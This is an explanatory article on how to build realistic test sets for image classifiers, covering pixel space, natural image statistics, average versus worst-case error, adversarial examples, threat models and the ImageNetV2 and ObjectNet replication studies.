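# Building realistic test sets for vision models: natural images or the whole pixel space

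## Pixel space, natural images and what a test set measures

A vision model is a computer program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns an answer about it, such as the label "cat" or a list of the objects in view. Developers measure its accuracy by running it on a test set, a collection of images with known correct answers, and counting the mistakes. That count describes the model's behaviour on those particular images. Anyone who wants to predict its behaviour on other images has to specify which ones, and this is difficult because a model can process far more images than any camera will ever produce.

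### An image as a list of numbers

A digital image is a grid of pixels. In a colour image, each pixel stores three 8-bit numbers for the strengths of red, green and blue, so each strength takes one of 256 values. A small colour image, 64 pixels wide and 64 high, is therefore a list of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers, or 98,304 bits. Every setting of those bits is an image, so there are $2^{98{,}304}$ possible images of this size, or roughly $10^{29{,}592}$. If everyone who has ever lived had seen three images a second through sixty years of waking hours, humanity would have seen a few times $10^{20}$ images.

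Pixel space is the set of all arrays of pixel values that a model can take as input. *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (Duanmu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes each digital image as a single point in a space with one dimension per pixel, or one per colour value for colour images.

Nearly all points in pixel space look like the static on an untuned television. Two values drawn at random from 0 to 255 are within 16 steps of each other about one time in eight, whereas in an ordinary photograph most neighbouring values in the same colour channel are at least that close. The values in a 64 × 64 colour image can be split into 6,144 separate pairs of such neighbours. If every value is random, the probability that even half of these pairs are within 16 steps is below one in $10^{1{,}100}$, so nobody will ever get a photograph by drawing pixels at random.

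In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) estimate how many of the roughly $10^{9{,}860}$ possible greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels resemble photographs. They trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to assign a probability to each image. The photographs averaged 4.20 bits per pixel, compared with 8 if every possible image were equally likely. This corresponds to some $10^{5{,}180}$ ImageNet-like images, or about one in $10^{4{,}680}$ of all possible ones. The figure is an effective count based on one learned model, and no sharp border separates these images from the rest. They make up a tiny share of the pixel space, but still far outnumber the images in any test set. Duanmu and colleagues describe a similar problem in their own field, automatic image quality rating, where human raters can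 score a few thousand images at most, and those are scattered extremely thinly across the space.

### What sets natural images apart

Vision researchers use "natural image" to mean, roughly, the kind of image a camera produces when someone points it at the world, but usage varies. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, kept buildings and roads out of his photographs, while Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, includes people, vehicles and buildings and admits that the term is loose. The wider sense is more useful for testing, since most models will have to process images of buildings and roads.

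The most obvious regularity in photographs is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Randono illustrates this with a bet in which someone picks a photograph from a known collection, reveals the positions of two pixels and the brightness of one, and asks for the brightness of the other. He used STL10, a collection of small photographs, here in greyscale at 96 × 96 pixels. Average brightness in STL10 hardly depends on position, apart from a slight lightening towards the top, so knowing where the hidden pixel is helps little. Knowing the brightness of the other pixel helps a good deal if the two are close together. Correlation is highest between immediate neighbours and falls with distance, about equally in every direction. When Randono generated noise with the same average and spread as the photographs but without the correlation, the result looked like static.

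People can use this redundancy too. In their review *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (2001), Simoncelli and Olshausen describe an experiment by Kersten, who asked people to fill in missing pixels in images that stored 4 bits per pixel. He estimated from the share of correct guesses that a pixel carried only about 1.4 bits of information.

Another regularity shows up when one treats an image as a sum of waves. Broad, gradual changes in brightness are waves of low spatial frequency, fine detail is high frequency, and the power at a frequency measures how strongly it contributes. Static has the same power at every frequency. In six photographs from England and Greece, Field found that power fell roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the frequency. There is a neat reason to expect this. In two dimensions the frequencies between $f$ and $2f$ form a ring, and if power equals $k/u^2$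 at frequency $u$, for some constant $k$, the ring holds a total of

$$\int_{f}^{2f} \frac{k}{u^2}\, 2\pi u \, du = 2\pi k \ln 2 .$$

The result does not depend on the frequency $f$, so every band from $f$ to $2f$ contains the same power. The balance between coarse and fine structure therefore stays the same as the camera moves closer or further away.

Field used only six photographs, and he named scenes that should break the rule, including a field of grass and the night sky. In later measurements the exponent varies with the collection of images, but a steep fall in power seems common to all of them. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) describes Ruderman and Bialek's work in a New Jersey park, where the exponent was 1.81 rather than 2 and barely changed when Ruderman reduced every pixel to pure black or pure white. *Multiscale Relevance of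 Natural Images* (2023) reports 2.0 ± 0.1 for fifteen patches of one photograph. Randono's fit to STL10 is steeper, near 3.

The fall in power is not a reliable test of whether an image is natural. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) points out that mammograms also follow a power law, typically a steeper one, although X-rays form an image by quite different physics. More tellingly, Simoncelli and Olshausen show random noise that has the spectrum of a natural image but no edges or contours.

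The noise lacks objects. Batterman and Woodward describe how brightness tends to change slowly within an object and jump at the border with the next, a mixture of smooth areas and sudden edges that recurs at every scale. They argue that statistics on pairs of pixels are enough to judge whether two pixels belong to the same object, but that telling a dog from a cat takes relations among larger groups of pixels. Realism here means the degree to which an image could plausibly have come from a stated distribution. A realism filter that checks only the simple statistics will let through many images that show no objects.

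A common assumption, the manifold hypothesis, holds that natural images lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. If so, an image could change in a limited number of ways and remain natural, for instance as the light shifts or the object turns, but changing it in almost any other way would move it off the surface. Guth and colleagues report results that challenge simple versions of this hypothesis.

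### Average error and worst-case error

A test score is an estimate of average error, and an average needs a distribution. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label, and let $P$ be a distribution that fixes how often each pair of image and label turns up. The average error of the model under $P$ is

$$R_P(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[f(x) \neq y\big].$$

Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody can write $P$ down. Testers instead draw $n$ labelled images from it and take the fraction of mistakes,

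$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) \neq y_i\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. With more images the estimate settles down, but it settles on the error under whatever distribution the images came from. Ten thousand images drawn uniformly from pixel space would be ten thousand pictures of static, and the result would have no bearing on photographs.

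A worst-case claim has a different form. It concerns a set $S$ of images and ignores how often each one occurs:

$$W_S(f) = \max_{x\in S}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x) \neq y(x)\big].$$

Here $y(x)$ is the correct label of $x$. The value is 0 if the model is right on every image in $S$, and a single mistake anywhere makes it 1. One counterexample therefore refutes a claim that $W_S(f)=0$, while a sample without mistakes never establishes it. That takes a check of every member of $S$, or a mathematical proof that covers them all. (Learning theorists also speak of worst-case analysis when a guarantee must hold for any distribution $P$, however awkward, which is the sense in Batterman and Woodward. The maximum above runs over images.)

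The formula also requires every image in $S$ to have a correct label. The question "cat or dog?" has no right answer for a picture of static, so the worst case over all of pixel space is undefined for that task, and anyone making a worst-case claim has to choose a smaller set.

Suppose a model labels images from a camera pointed at a door as "open" or "closed". It is always right except when the top-left pixel is pure red, in which case it always outputs "open". If one image in 100,000 has such a pixel, the average error is at most 0.001%. A test set of 10,000 images will contain no such image about nine times in ten, and the model will then score 100%. Yet turning that one pixel red makes the model wrong on any picture of the closed door. If $S$ is the set of images that differ from any given closed-door picture in at most one pixel, then the worst-case error over $S$ is $W_S(f)=1$.

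The model is excellent if only the weather and passers-by determine what the camera records, but poor if a burglar with a red sticker can influence it. The two formulas describe the same model behaviour under different assumptions about who or what picks the images.

Researchers often combine them. They draw photographs from $P$, surround each with a small set of altered versions, and count the photographs for which at least one version fools the model:

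$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\text{there is a change } r \text{ with } \lVert r\rVert \le \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x+r)\neq y\big].$$

The size limit $\varepsilon$ is meant to keep the original photograph's label correct for all its altered versions, which is called label preservation. When single-pixel changes are allowed, the door model's combined error is the share of photographs that show a closed door.

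### Adversarial examples and distribution shift

The door model is an invention, but Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that real networks had much the same weakness. They started from an image $x$ that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that produced it:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m ,$$

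with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and $m$ the number of values in the image. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they settled for an approximate search. They named the resulting images adversarial examples. The term has since widened to any input chosen by search to make a model err, but the usual case is still a photograph with a change too small to notice.

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one small network misclassified 1.64% of the test set. Changes found by search, with an average size of 0.058, or about 15 of the 256 brightness steps, reduced its accuracy on the training digits to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than those changes, caused no errors in the same network. On AlexNet, a network for classifying photographs, an average change of 0.0065, less than two brightness steps, was enough to cause errors, and in the examples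 shown the network labelled every altered image an ostrich.

These figures don't describe current models, since they come from networks that are more than a decade old and were small even for classifying digits. They still show that a network can have a low test error and fail almost completely in the worst case.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the much larger effect of a searched change than a random one mainly to the networks' linear behaviour. A simple example is a model that multiplies each of the 12,288 values of a small colour image by a weight and decides by the sum of the results. If all the weights have the same size $w$, some positive and some negative, then shifting every value by one brightness step in the direction that raises the total will raise it by $12{,}288\,w$. If the directions are random instead, most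 of the shifts cancel, and the total typically moves by about $\sqrt{12{,}288}\,w \approx 111\,w$. The searched change is therefore about 111 times as effective as a random one of equal size, and this ratio grows with the number of pixels. Real networks are not linear throughout, so the example illustrates the effect but does not fully explain it.

Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image rarely hits. A test set of ordinary photographs would therefore hardly ever contain one, and enlarging the set is a very slow way to find them.

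A test score can also mislead when there is no adversary. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested or used on, and it can make either of two assumptions false. The standard theory that Batterman and Woodward describe assumes that training and test images come from the same distribution. Users of a test score usually assume that this is also the deployment distribution, which is how often each possible image reaches the model in actual use.

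Suppose another door model errs on 1% of daytime images and 30% of night-time ones. Its error is about 1.3% on a test set with 1% night-time images, but 6.8% at a site where 20% of the images are taken at night. The error is about five times as high only because the proportions of day and night images have changed. It can rise further if the new site also has kinds of images that the test set lacks, such as a door half hidden by snow.

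Adversarial examples and distribution shift can overlap. Once people search for inputs that fool a deployed model and feed it the ones they find, those inputs are part of its deployment distribution, however improbable they were before. So the fact that no ordinary camera would have produced an image is not enough reason to dismiss it.

On the other hand, a test set that covered every possible array of pixels would be almost entirely static. Testers therefore have to choose which part of pixel space to cover. There are many options between the photographs a model is likely to receive and the whole space, and each would reveal some failures and miss others.

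## Deciding which images the test has to stand for

Before collecting images, a tester has to decide which images the results should apply to. That depends on what produces the images, whether anyone picks them to cause an error, what people can still recognise in them, and how serious an error would be. These factors can differ between uses of the same model, so one model may need several test sets.

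### What produces the images

A car's front camera, an office scanner and a phone's screenshot button produce different kinds of image. Scanners produce flat, evenly lit pages. Screenshots contain sharp text and large areas of exactly one colour, and models can fail on them in ways that tests on photographs do not reveal. A website that accepts uploads may receive all of these, as well as drawings and files made without a camera or scanner.

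If a single camera supplies every image, the tester can describe the images by the conditions the camera works in. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system is meant to work, and regulators now use the idea too. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of a related UN draft, a manufacturer has to describe where the vehicle may drive, the type and condition of the roads, their speed limits, the weather and light, and the other traffic. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles in service and investigate safety-related events, which may reveal conditions they had overlooked.

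Aviation also uses the term "operational design domain." Under current guidelines from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), anyone who wants to certify a machine-learning component has to demonstrate the "completeness" of this domain (Stefani, 2026). EASA also expects evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within the domain its makers have declared. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to arrive at that domain and calls this a key remaining challenge.

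Even a short list of conditions produces many combinations: five types of road, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and four levels of traffic make 240. A tester can check that each combination appears in the test set, but each one covers far more images than anyone could collect. The list also leaves out how often each combination occurs, so it defines a set of scenes without the distribution over them that a tester needs to calculate an average error.

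### Whether anyone picks images to cause an error

A person can deliberately pick out the images a particular model gets wrong, while bad weather makes some images hard to read whichever model is used. Security researchers describe such a person with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attackers by how freely they can choose the image.

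| What limits the attacker | Who chooses the starting image | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may be able to detect the change | Chance | No convincing case found |
| The content has to survive, however obvious the change | Chance | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The image has to look genuine to a person | The attacker | Wearing a disguise that gets past both a face-recognition camera and a guard |
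| The image has to deliver a certain kind of content | The attacker | Putting an advertisement in a picture attached to spam |
| Nothing | The attacker | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Research on defences concentrated on the most restricted attacker. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty recent papers that start from a randomly drawn image and let the attacker change it only within a size limit, like the $\varepsilon$ in the formula for combined error above. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, but found no compelling example. Subtle changes often help an attacker, but an attacker who can't make them can usually make obvious ones instead. For example, someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers only want to follow the fight.

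A limit on the size of a change is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but in most pictures it counts as a large change because it alters so many pixel values.

Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence for MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits. The defence was a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and other researchers had tried and failed to break it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and altered only background pixels more than two pixels from a pen stroke. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a straight line across the image at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the network, and typically needed six attempts to cause an error. The defence is now nine years old and its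 images are tiny, so the figures don't apply to current models. The experiment still shows that a result for one set of altered images can fail completely to carry over to another set that people read just as easily.

An attacker who can submit many images may succeed without altering any, by sending ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many of the defences they reviewed made it easier by increasing the error on unaltered images.

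Small pixel changes are also a doubtful choice for testing ordinary use. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, consider them more relevant to security testing, because a camera would rarely produce them unless it malfunctioned. Since the security example is also missing, there is little practical reason to build a whole test around them. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, still considers studying them useful basic research into how networks work.

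### What people can still recognise

A tester can count an error only if the image has a correct answer. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task. Most conventional software can check its own inputs, as when a square-root function rejects a negative number. But a network that classifies animals will label even a picture of a car as an animal.

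Validity is easy to confuse with naturalness and realism. Realism depends on a stated distribution of inputs. An underwater photograph is natural but is not a realistic input for a car's camera, while a screenshot is a realistic input for a computer help desk even though it isn't natural. Validity depends on the task. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a digitally edited picture of a dog, which may look extremely unrealistic but is valid for an animal classifier because people still recognise an animal in it. A photograph of a car can be natural and still be invalid for the same classifier.

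A realism filter would therefore remove the edited dog, while a validity filter would keep it. Neither filter guarantees that an altered image has kept its label. If someone repaints a 30 sign as an 80 sign, the picture is valid and may be realistic, but a tester who still expects "30" will count the correct answer, "80," as an error.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in telling pictures of birds from pictures of bicycles. Attackers could submit any image, including a photograph, a drawing or an altered file. The only requirement was that every human judge agreed the image was obviously a bird or obviously a bicycle.

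The defenders, who built the models, had to publish their code, so attackers could search for weaknesses directly. A model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and a single confident mistake defeated it. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the organisers kept a private set of clean images on which a model could abstain at most 20% of the time. Half of the prize money was to go to the first model that survived for 90 days.

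This is a worst-case test over a set $S$ that people define by looking at images one at a time. Anyone can check whether a proposed image belongs to $S$, even though nobody can list all its members. The judges decide the correct label, but the test leaves out every image they disagree about. If one judge had doubts about a blurred shape on a wet road, the test would not penalize a model that was confidently wrong about it.

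The organisers began with a warm-up that used fixed attacks, including small pixel changes and rotated or shifted pictures. On Google's project page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet scores 100% on clean images but only 1.6% and 4.0% on two sets of small pixel changes. An entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, dated December 2019, scores 100% on both the clean images and every attack. These scores exclude the fifth of the images on which a model was least confident. Google announced that it was verifying the entry and preparing the full contest. The page still carries that announcement and lists no results from a full contest. Brown and colleagues had expected some entries to succeed by fitting the fixed attacks, so a perfect warm-up score is no evidence that a model would have withstood attackers who could choose any image.

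Human recognition can also set a limit on how far a tester should alter a photograph. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that a model's answers should hold up under any change that leaves human answers unaffected. To find that range, they applied eight kinds of change to photographs, including blur, frost and added noise, and measured the visible damage:

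$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the image,}\\ 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the altered version, and VIF (visual information fidelity) is an automatic quality score that equals 1 when nothing has been lost. About 2,000 people saw images for 200 milliseconds each and answered "car" or "not car". For each kind of change, Hu and colleagues looked for the level of damage at which human accuracy dropped significantly.

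With ImageNet photographs, people tolerated frost up to a damage score of 0.84, but random colour changes only up to 0.48. On CIFAR-10, which has much smaller pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61. Hu and colleagues stress that these limits hold for one task and one kind of image. Recognising a car at a glance is easier than reading the number on a road sign, so a tester of road-sign classifiers would have to repeat the experiment.

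ImageNet-C, an existing benchmark, consists of ImageNet photographs altered at five preset strengths. Its brightness changes go beyond what people tolerated, so some of its images are unfair by this standard. It also leaves out images that people could still handle, because its noise, frost and blur stop short of the human limit.

None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met their requirements with 95% confidence, but for the ImageNet models this is weaker evidence than it sounds. ResNet50, a standard network, scored 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% on noisy versions. To pass, its shortfall $\Delta$ had to satisfy

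$$\Delta + 1.645\,\sigma \le 0 ,$$

where $\sigma$, the spread between repeated samples, was 0.61 percentage points. ResNet50 would have had to score a full point higher on the noisy images than on the originals, which would have taken it above 100%. The shortfalls on CIFAR-10 are harder to dismiss, as they reached 8 points. All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, so the method is of more interest now than the scores.

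The method is limited to altered versions of existing photographs. Human accuracy across a group of images can also stay steady even if a few have become unreadable. Hu and colleagues sampled all strengths of a change equally, though they acknowledge that heavy snow matters less for cars in the tropics.

### What an error costs

The formulas for average error in the previous section count every mistake equally. If some mistakes are worse than others, the tester can replace the count with a cost $c$ that depends on the model's answer and the correct label:

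$$C_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[c(f(x),y)\big].$$

Suppose one road-sign classifier misreads 20 stop signs in a test of 10,000 signs, and another misreads 60 speed limits by one step. If each missed stop sign counts as 100 units of harm and each misread limit as 5, the first classifier does nearly seven times as much harm as the second (2,000 units versus 300) with a third as many errors.

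Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a model should be easier to attack if its errors cover more of the input space. Goodfellow disagrees in a separate passage of the same paper, arguing that how much they cover rarely matters. He says testers should ask how often errors will occur in use and how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He considers it usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

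A simple calculation puts this into practice. Let a share $q$ of the images come from attackers. Suppose an ordinary classifier errs on 1% of normal images and 90% of attacked ones, while a hardened classifier errs on 4% and 40%. The hardened one makes fewer errors overall if

$$q > \frac{4-1}{(4-1)+(90-40)} \approx 5.7\% .$$

If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an accidental one, the threshold falls to about 0.6%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real comparison by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow in which the hardened model was worth choosing only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A tester who reports a single score has in effect chosen a value for $q$, and for most test sets of photographs that value is zero.

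### One road-sign classifier and three sets of images

A carmaker might want to use a road-sign classifier in ordinary driving, worry about people tampering with signs, and also plan to offer the classifier on a public website.

For ordinary driving, the operational design domain defines which conditions the test should cover, and recordings from real journeys show how often each occurs. The tester still has to decide whether to average over frames or over signs. At 30 frames a second, a car that waits next to a stop sign for a minute records 1,800 nearly identical frames, while a sign it passes in two seconds appears in only 60. Averaging over frames would give the first sign 30 times the weight of the second, so averaging over signs is usually more informative. The test should also include unusual scenes that occur without an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues mention stop signs blown over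 by the wind and pedestrians wearing shirts printed with road signs.

A sticker placed on a sign to fool a classifier has to work from a range of distances and angles and in changing light, so it makes sense to treat a whole approach to the sign as one test case. But the attacker doesn't need to be subtle. Gilmer and colleagues point out that putting a bag over a stop sign or knocking it down takes far less skill than designing a pattern that fools a network.

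These attacks need different tests. If a driver could still read the sign through the stickers, the original label is still correct and a wrong answer is an error. If a bag hides the sign, the image is no longer a valid input for the classifier, and the tester has to test whether the whole vehicle can handle a missing sign. If someone has swapped the stop sign for a genuine speed-limit sign, a classifier that reads the speed limit is correct even though the car is in danger, and no test set of images can measure that risk.

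The website may receive any file. Users might upload a child's drawing of a stop sign, a screenshot from a driving game or a photo of a sign from a country that the developers never considered. Small pixel changes are practical here because the attacker controls every value in the file, but so is any other change to the image. People with no apparent expertise are good at finding images that fool a model. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter of users who had fooled a hot-dog recognition app, including one who used a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

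The rules of the bird-or-bicycle contest suit the website well: accept any image that judges label unanimously, allow the classifier to abstain, and look for confident mistakes. Most uploads may show no road sign, so the classifier must be able to answer "no sign", and the test needs images for which that answer is correct. The website's range of images is by far the widest of the three, but a mistake may cause only brief annoyance, so the carmaker could reasonably put most of its effort into the narrower tests. Ordinary driving is the only case where the carmaker can gather suitable images just by leaving its cameras running.

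## Collecting photographs, and the selection that comes with them

Most researchers have no fleet of cars to record from, so they collect their test photographs from the web. Someone has already chosen to take, keep and upload each of those photographs. The researchers then choose search terms and ask people which of the results to keep. In practice, the images they call natural are the ones selected by this process.

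For a test set built by searching for one label at a time, a rough formula is

$$P_{\text{test}}(x \mid y) \;\propto\; u(x)\; s(x\mid y)\; v(x,y).$$

Here $u(x)$ is how common images like $x$ are on the websites, $s(x\mid y)$ is the chance that a search for the label $y$ returns such an image, and $v(x,y)$ is the chance that human annotators confirm the label. Suppose that, relative to how often people see them, cats facing the camera are five times as common online as cats half hidden under a sofa. If a search is four times as likely to return an image of a cat facing the camera, and annotators are twice as likely to confirm its label, the test set will overrepresent these cats by a factor of 40 relative to the hidden ones.

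### How ImageNet's makers chose its photographs

In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they built the version of ImageNet that most researchers use. It has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The test labels are secret, so most published accuracies are measured on the validation images.

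ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. In 2010 the organisers drew 1,000 classes at random and removed obscure ones. In 2011 they dropped classes such as "New Zealand beach", because nobody can draw a bounding box around a beach, and in 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds. ImageNet now has 120 breeds with 50 validation images each, so 6,000 of the 50,000 images test whether a model can tell dog breeds apart, a larger share than any deployment distribution is likely to have.

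For each class, the organisers then queried several image search engines. They used all the WordNet synonyms, added words from the parent class (for example "whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Each query returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images, which favours photographs that someone described with the right word and that the engine ranks highly.

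That ranking may depend on a vision model. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) avoids Google's image search because such engines use algorithms trained on cleanly labelled examples and their results change over time. Instead, it takes images for 100 ImageNet classes from searches on Flickr, a photo-sharing website, without any human checking. Only 10–50% of the labels were correct, depending on the class. Annotators therefore have many images to remove, and how they do it strongly affects what remains.

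ImageNet's annotators worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They saw candidate images with a definition of the class and selected the ones that showed an object of that class. The instructions told them to accept objects that were partly hidden or surrounded by clutter, but an image got into the dataset only if a convincing majority selected it. The number of votes required varied by class, because people agree more easily on "cat" than on "Burmese cat". The vote works against the instructions, because some annotators will miss an object that is hard to see.

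The objects in the resulting images are fairly large, filling 35.8% of the picture in the average ImageNet class, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark with 20 classes. Russakovsky and colleagues point out that ImageNet still has 537 classes whose objects are on average as small as PASCAL's.

### Repeating the procedure

If ImageNet represented a well-defined distribution, models should score about the same on a second test set built by following the same steps. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They searched Flickr for photographs uploaded at around the same time as ImageNet's, had at least ten Mechanical Turk workers judge each one, and selected 10,000 images for the new set, ImageNetV2. Every model they tested did worse on it, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The model that scored best on the original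 images fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Let $P$ and $P'$ be the distributions behind the old and new test sets. In the notation used earlier for average error, the difference between the two measured errors has three parts:

$$\hat R_{\text{old}}-\hat R_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{(\hat R_{\text{old}}-R_P)}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{(R_P-R_{P'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(R_{P'}-\hat R_{\text{new}})}_{\text{chance}} .$$

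Chance can't explain the drop, since with 10,000 images it accounts for about one point either way. Overfitting was the obvious suspect, because researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the same validation images. If it were the main cause, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old. In fact the accuracies followed

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} \approx 1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\% ,$$

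so each point gained on the old images brought slightly more than a point on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution had probably changed despite their efforts, although they could not rule out a form of overfitting that costs every model the same amount.

They also showed how much the annotators' votes matter. The selection frequency of an image is the share of annotators who confirm its label. They built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, using a different rule for each, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

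| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original images |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most-selected images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the strictest and the loosest rule, which is about the spread among all the convolutional networks in the study that were better than AlexNet. Yet "correctly labelled Flickr photographs of 1,000 classes" is an accurate description of every one of these sets.

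The first row is puzzling because the original images had an average selection frequency of 71% in the same experiment, so the new ones should have been no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, offer an explanation based on noise in the votes. They compare the problem to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that came up heads each time, the two groups look identical, but on later flips the fair coins will land heads about half the time.

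The Flickr pool contained many images with low true frequencies, and some of them got a high count from ten annotators by luck. ImageNet's images had already survived one vote, so their high counts were less likely to be luck. In a simplified model, matching with $n$ annotators gives a set whose true frequencies $s$ follow

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{Flickr}}(s),$$

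where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the shape of the Flickr distribution. With $\alpha=\beta=2$, the values Engstrom and colleagues use for illustration, ten annotators produce a mixture that is 71% ImageNet-like and 29% like the unfiltered pool. Forty annotators would reduce the unfiltered part to 9%.

To check this on the real images, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 annotators per image, with old and new images mixed in the same grids. The original images now averaged a selection frequency of 85.2%, and the ImageNetV2 images only 80.7%. Both figures are higher than in the first experiment, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and screened the workers, but this should have affected both sets alike, since the workers could not tell which set an image came from. The bias also showed up in Recht and colleagues' own raw votes. When five annotators' votes decided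 which images to keep, those votes overstated the selection frequency by 2–3% compared with other annotators' votes on the same images.

After weighting the new images to match the remeasured frequencies, the average drop shrank from 11.7 to 5.7 points. A statistical model that also allows for the remaining noise in the votes reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. Another standard correction gave 4.6 points, so the exact size of the remaining drop depends on the method. The slope of the line fell to 1.01 ± 0.09, so there is no longer evidence that better models lose less on new images, and there is still no clear sign of overfitting. Part of the remaining drop could come from a change in annotators' standards over the years, since the original images had to satisfy both the old annotators and the new ones.

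This correction changes the explanation for the drop, but the models' accuracy was still about 12 points lower on ImageNetV2. Both teams found that accuracy falls on images that annotators are less likely to select. The correction doesn't directly cover CIFAR-10, which Recht and colleagues also replicated. For that replication, two of the researchers labelled the images themselves instead of matching crowd votes, and accuracy still dropped by 3 to 15 points.

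### Staging photographs to break correlations

Repeating the procedure also repeats its preferences. Photographs on the web tend to show chairs upright, on a floor and from the front, so a model can use the floor as a clue. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, avoided this by having the photographs taken to order. Workers photographed objects in their own homes, following instructions about which object to use, how to turn it, where to put it and where to take the picture from. The instructions for each picture came from random draws, so if $b$ is the background, $r$ the rotation and $v$ the viewpoint, the intended distribution for every class $y$ is

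$$P(b,r,v\mid y) = P(b)\,P(r)\,P(v).$$

None of the three then provides any information about the class. ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. On those 113 classes, six well-known models from 2012 to 2018 showed a 40–45% drop in performance, even though the objects were mostly centred and unobstructed.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the controls, but ObjectNet also differs from ImageNet in other ways, such as who takes the pictures and what homes they live in. A comparison within ObjectNet isolates the effect of the controls better. Each image has a record of its background, rotation and viewpoint, so a tester can see whether the same model does worse on overturned chairs than on upright ones.

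These records also help correct for the random instructions, which gave ObjectNet far more overturned chairs than any ordinary home has. Suppose a model is right on 90% of objects in a usual pose and 40% of the others. If a quarter of the test images show usual poses, it scores 52.5%. In a home where 95% of objects are in a usual pose, it would be right 87.5% of the time. The tester can convert one figure into the other by reweighting, but only for properties that someone recorded.

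Staging photographs also restricts which objects can appear in them. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) notes that ObjectNet's objects are indoor ones that many people own and can move, and that none are very large.

### Keeping only the photographs a model gets wrong

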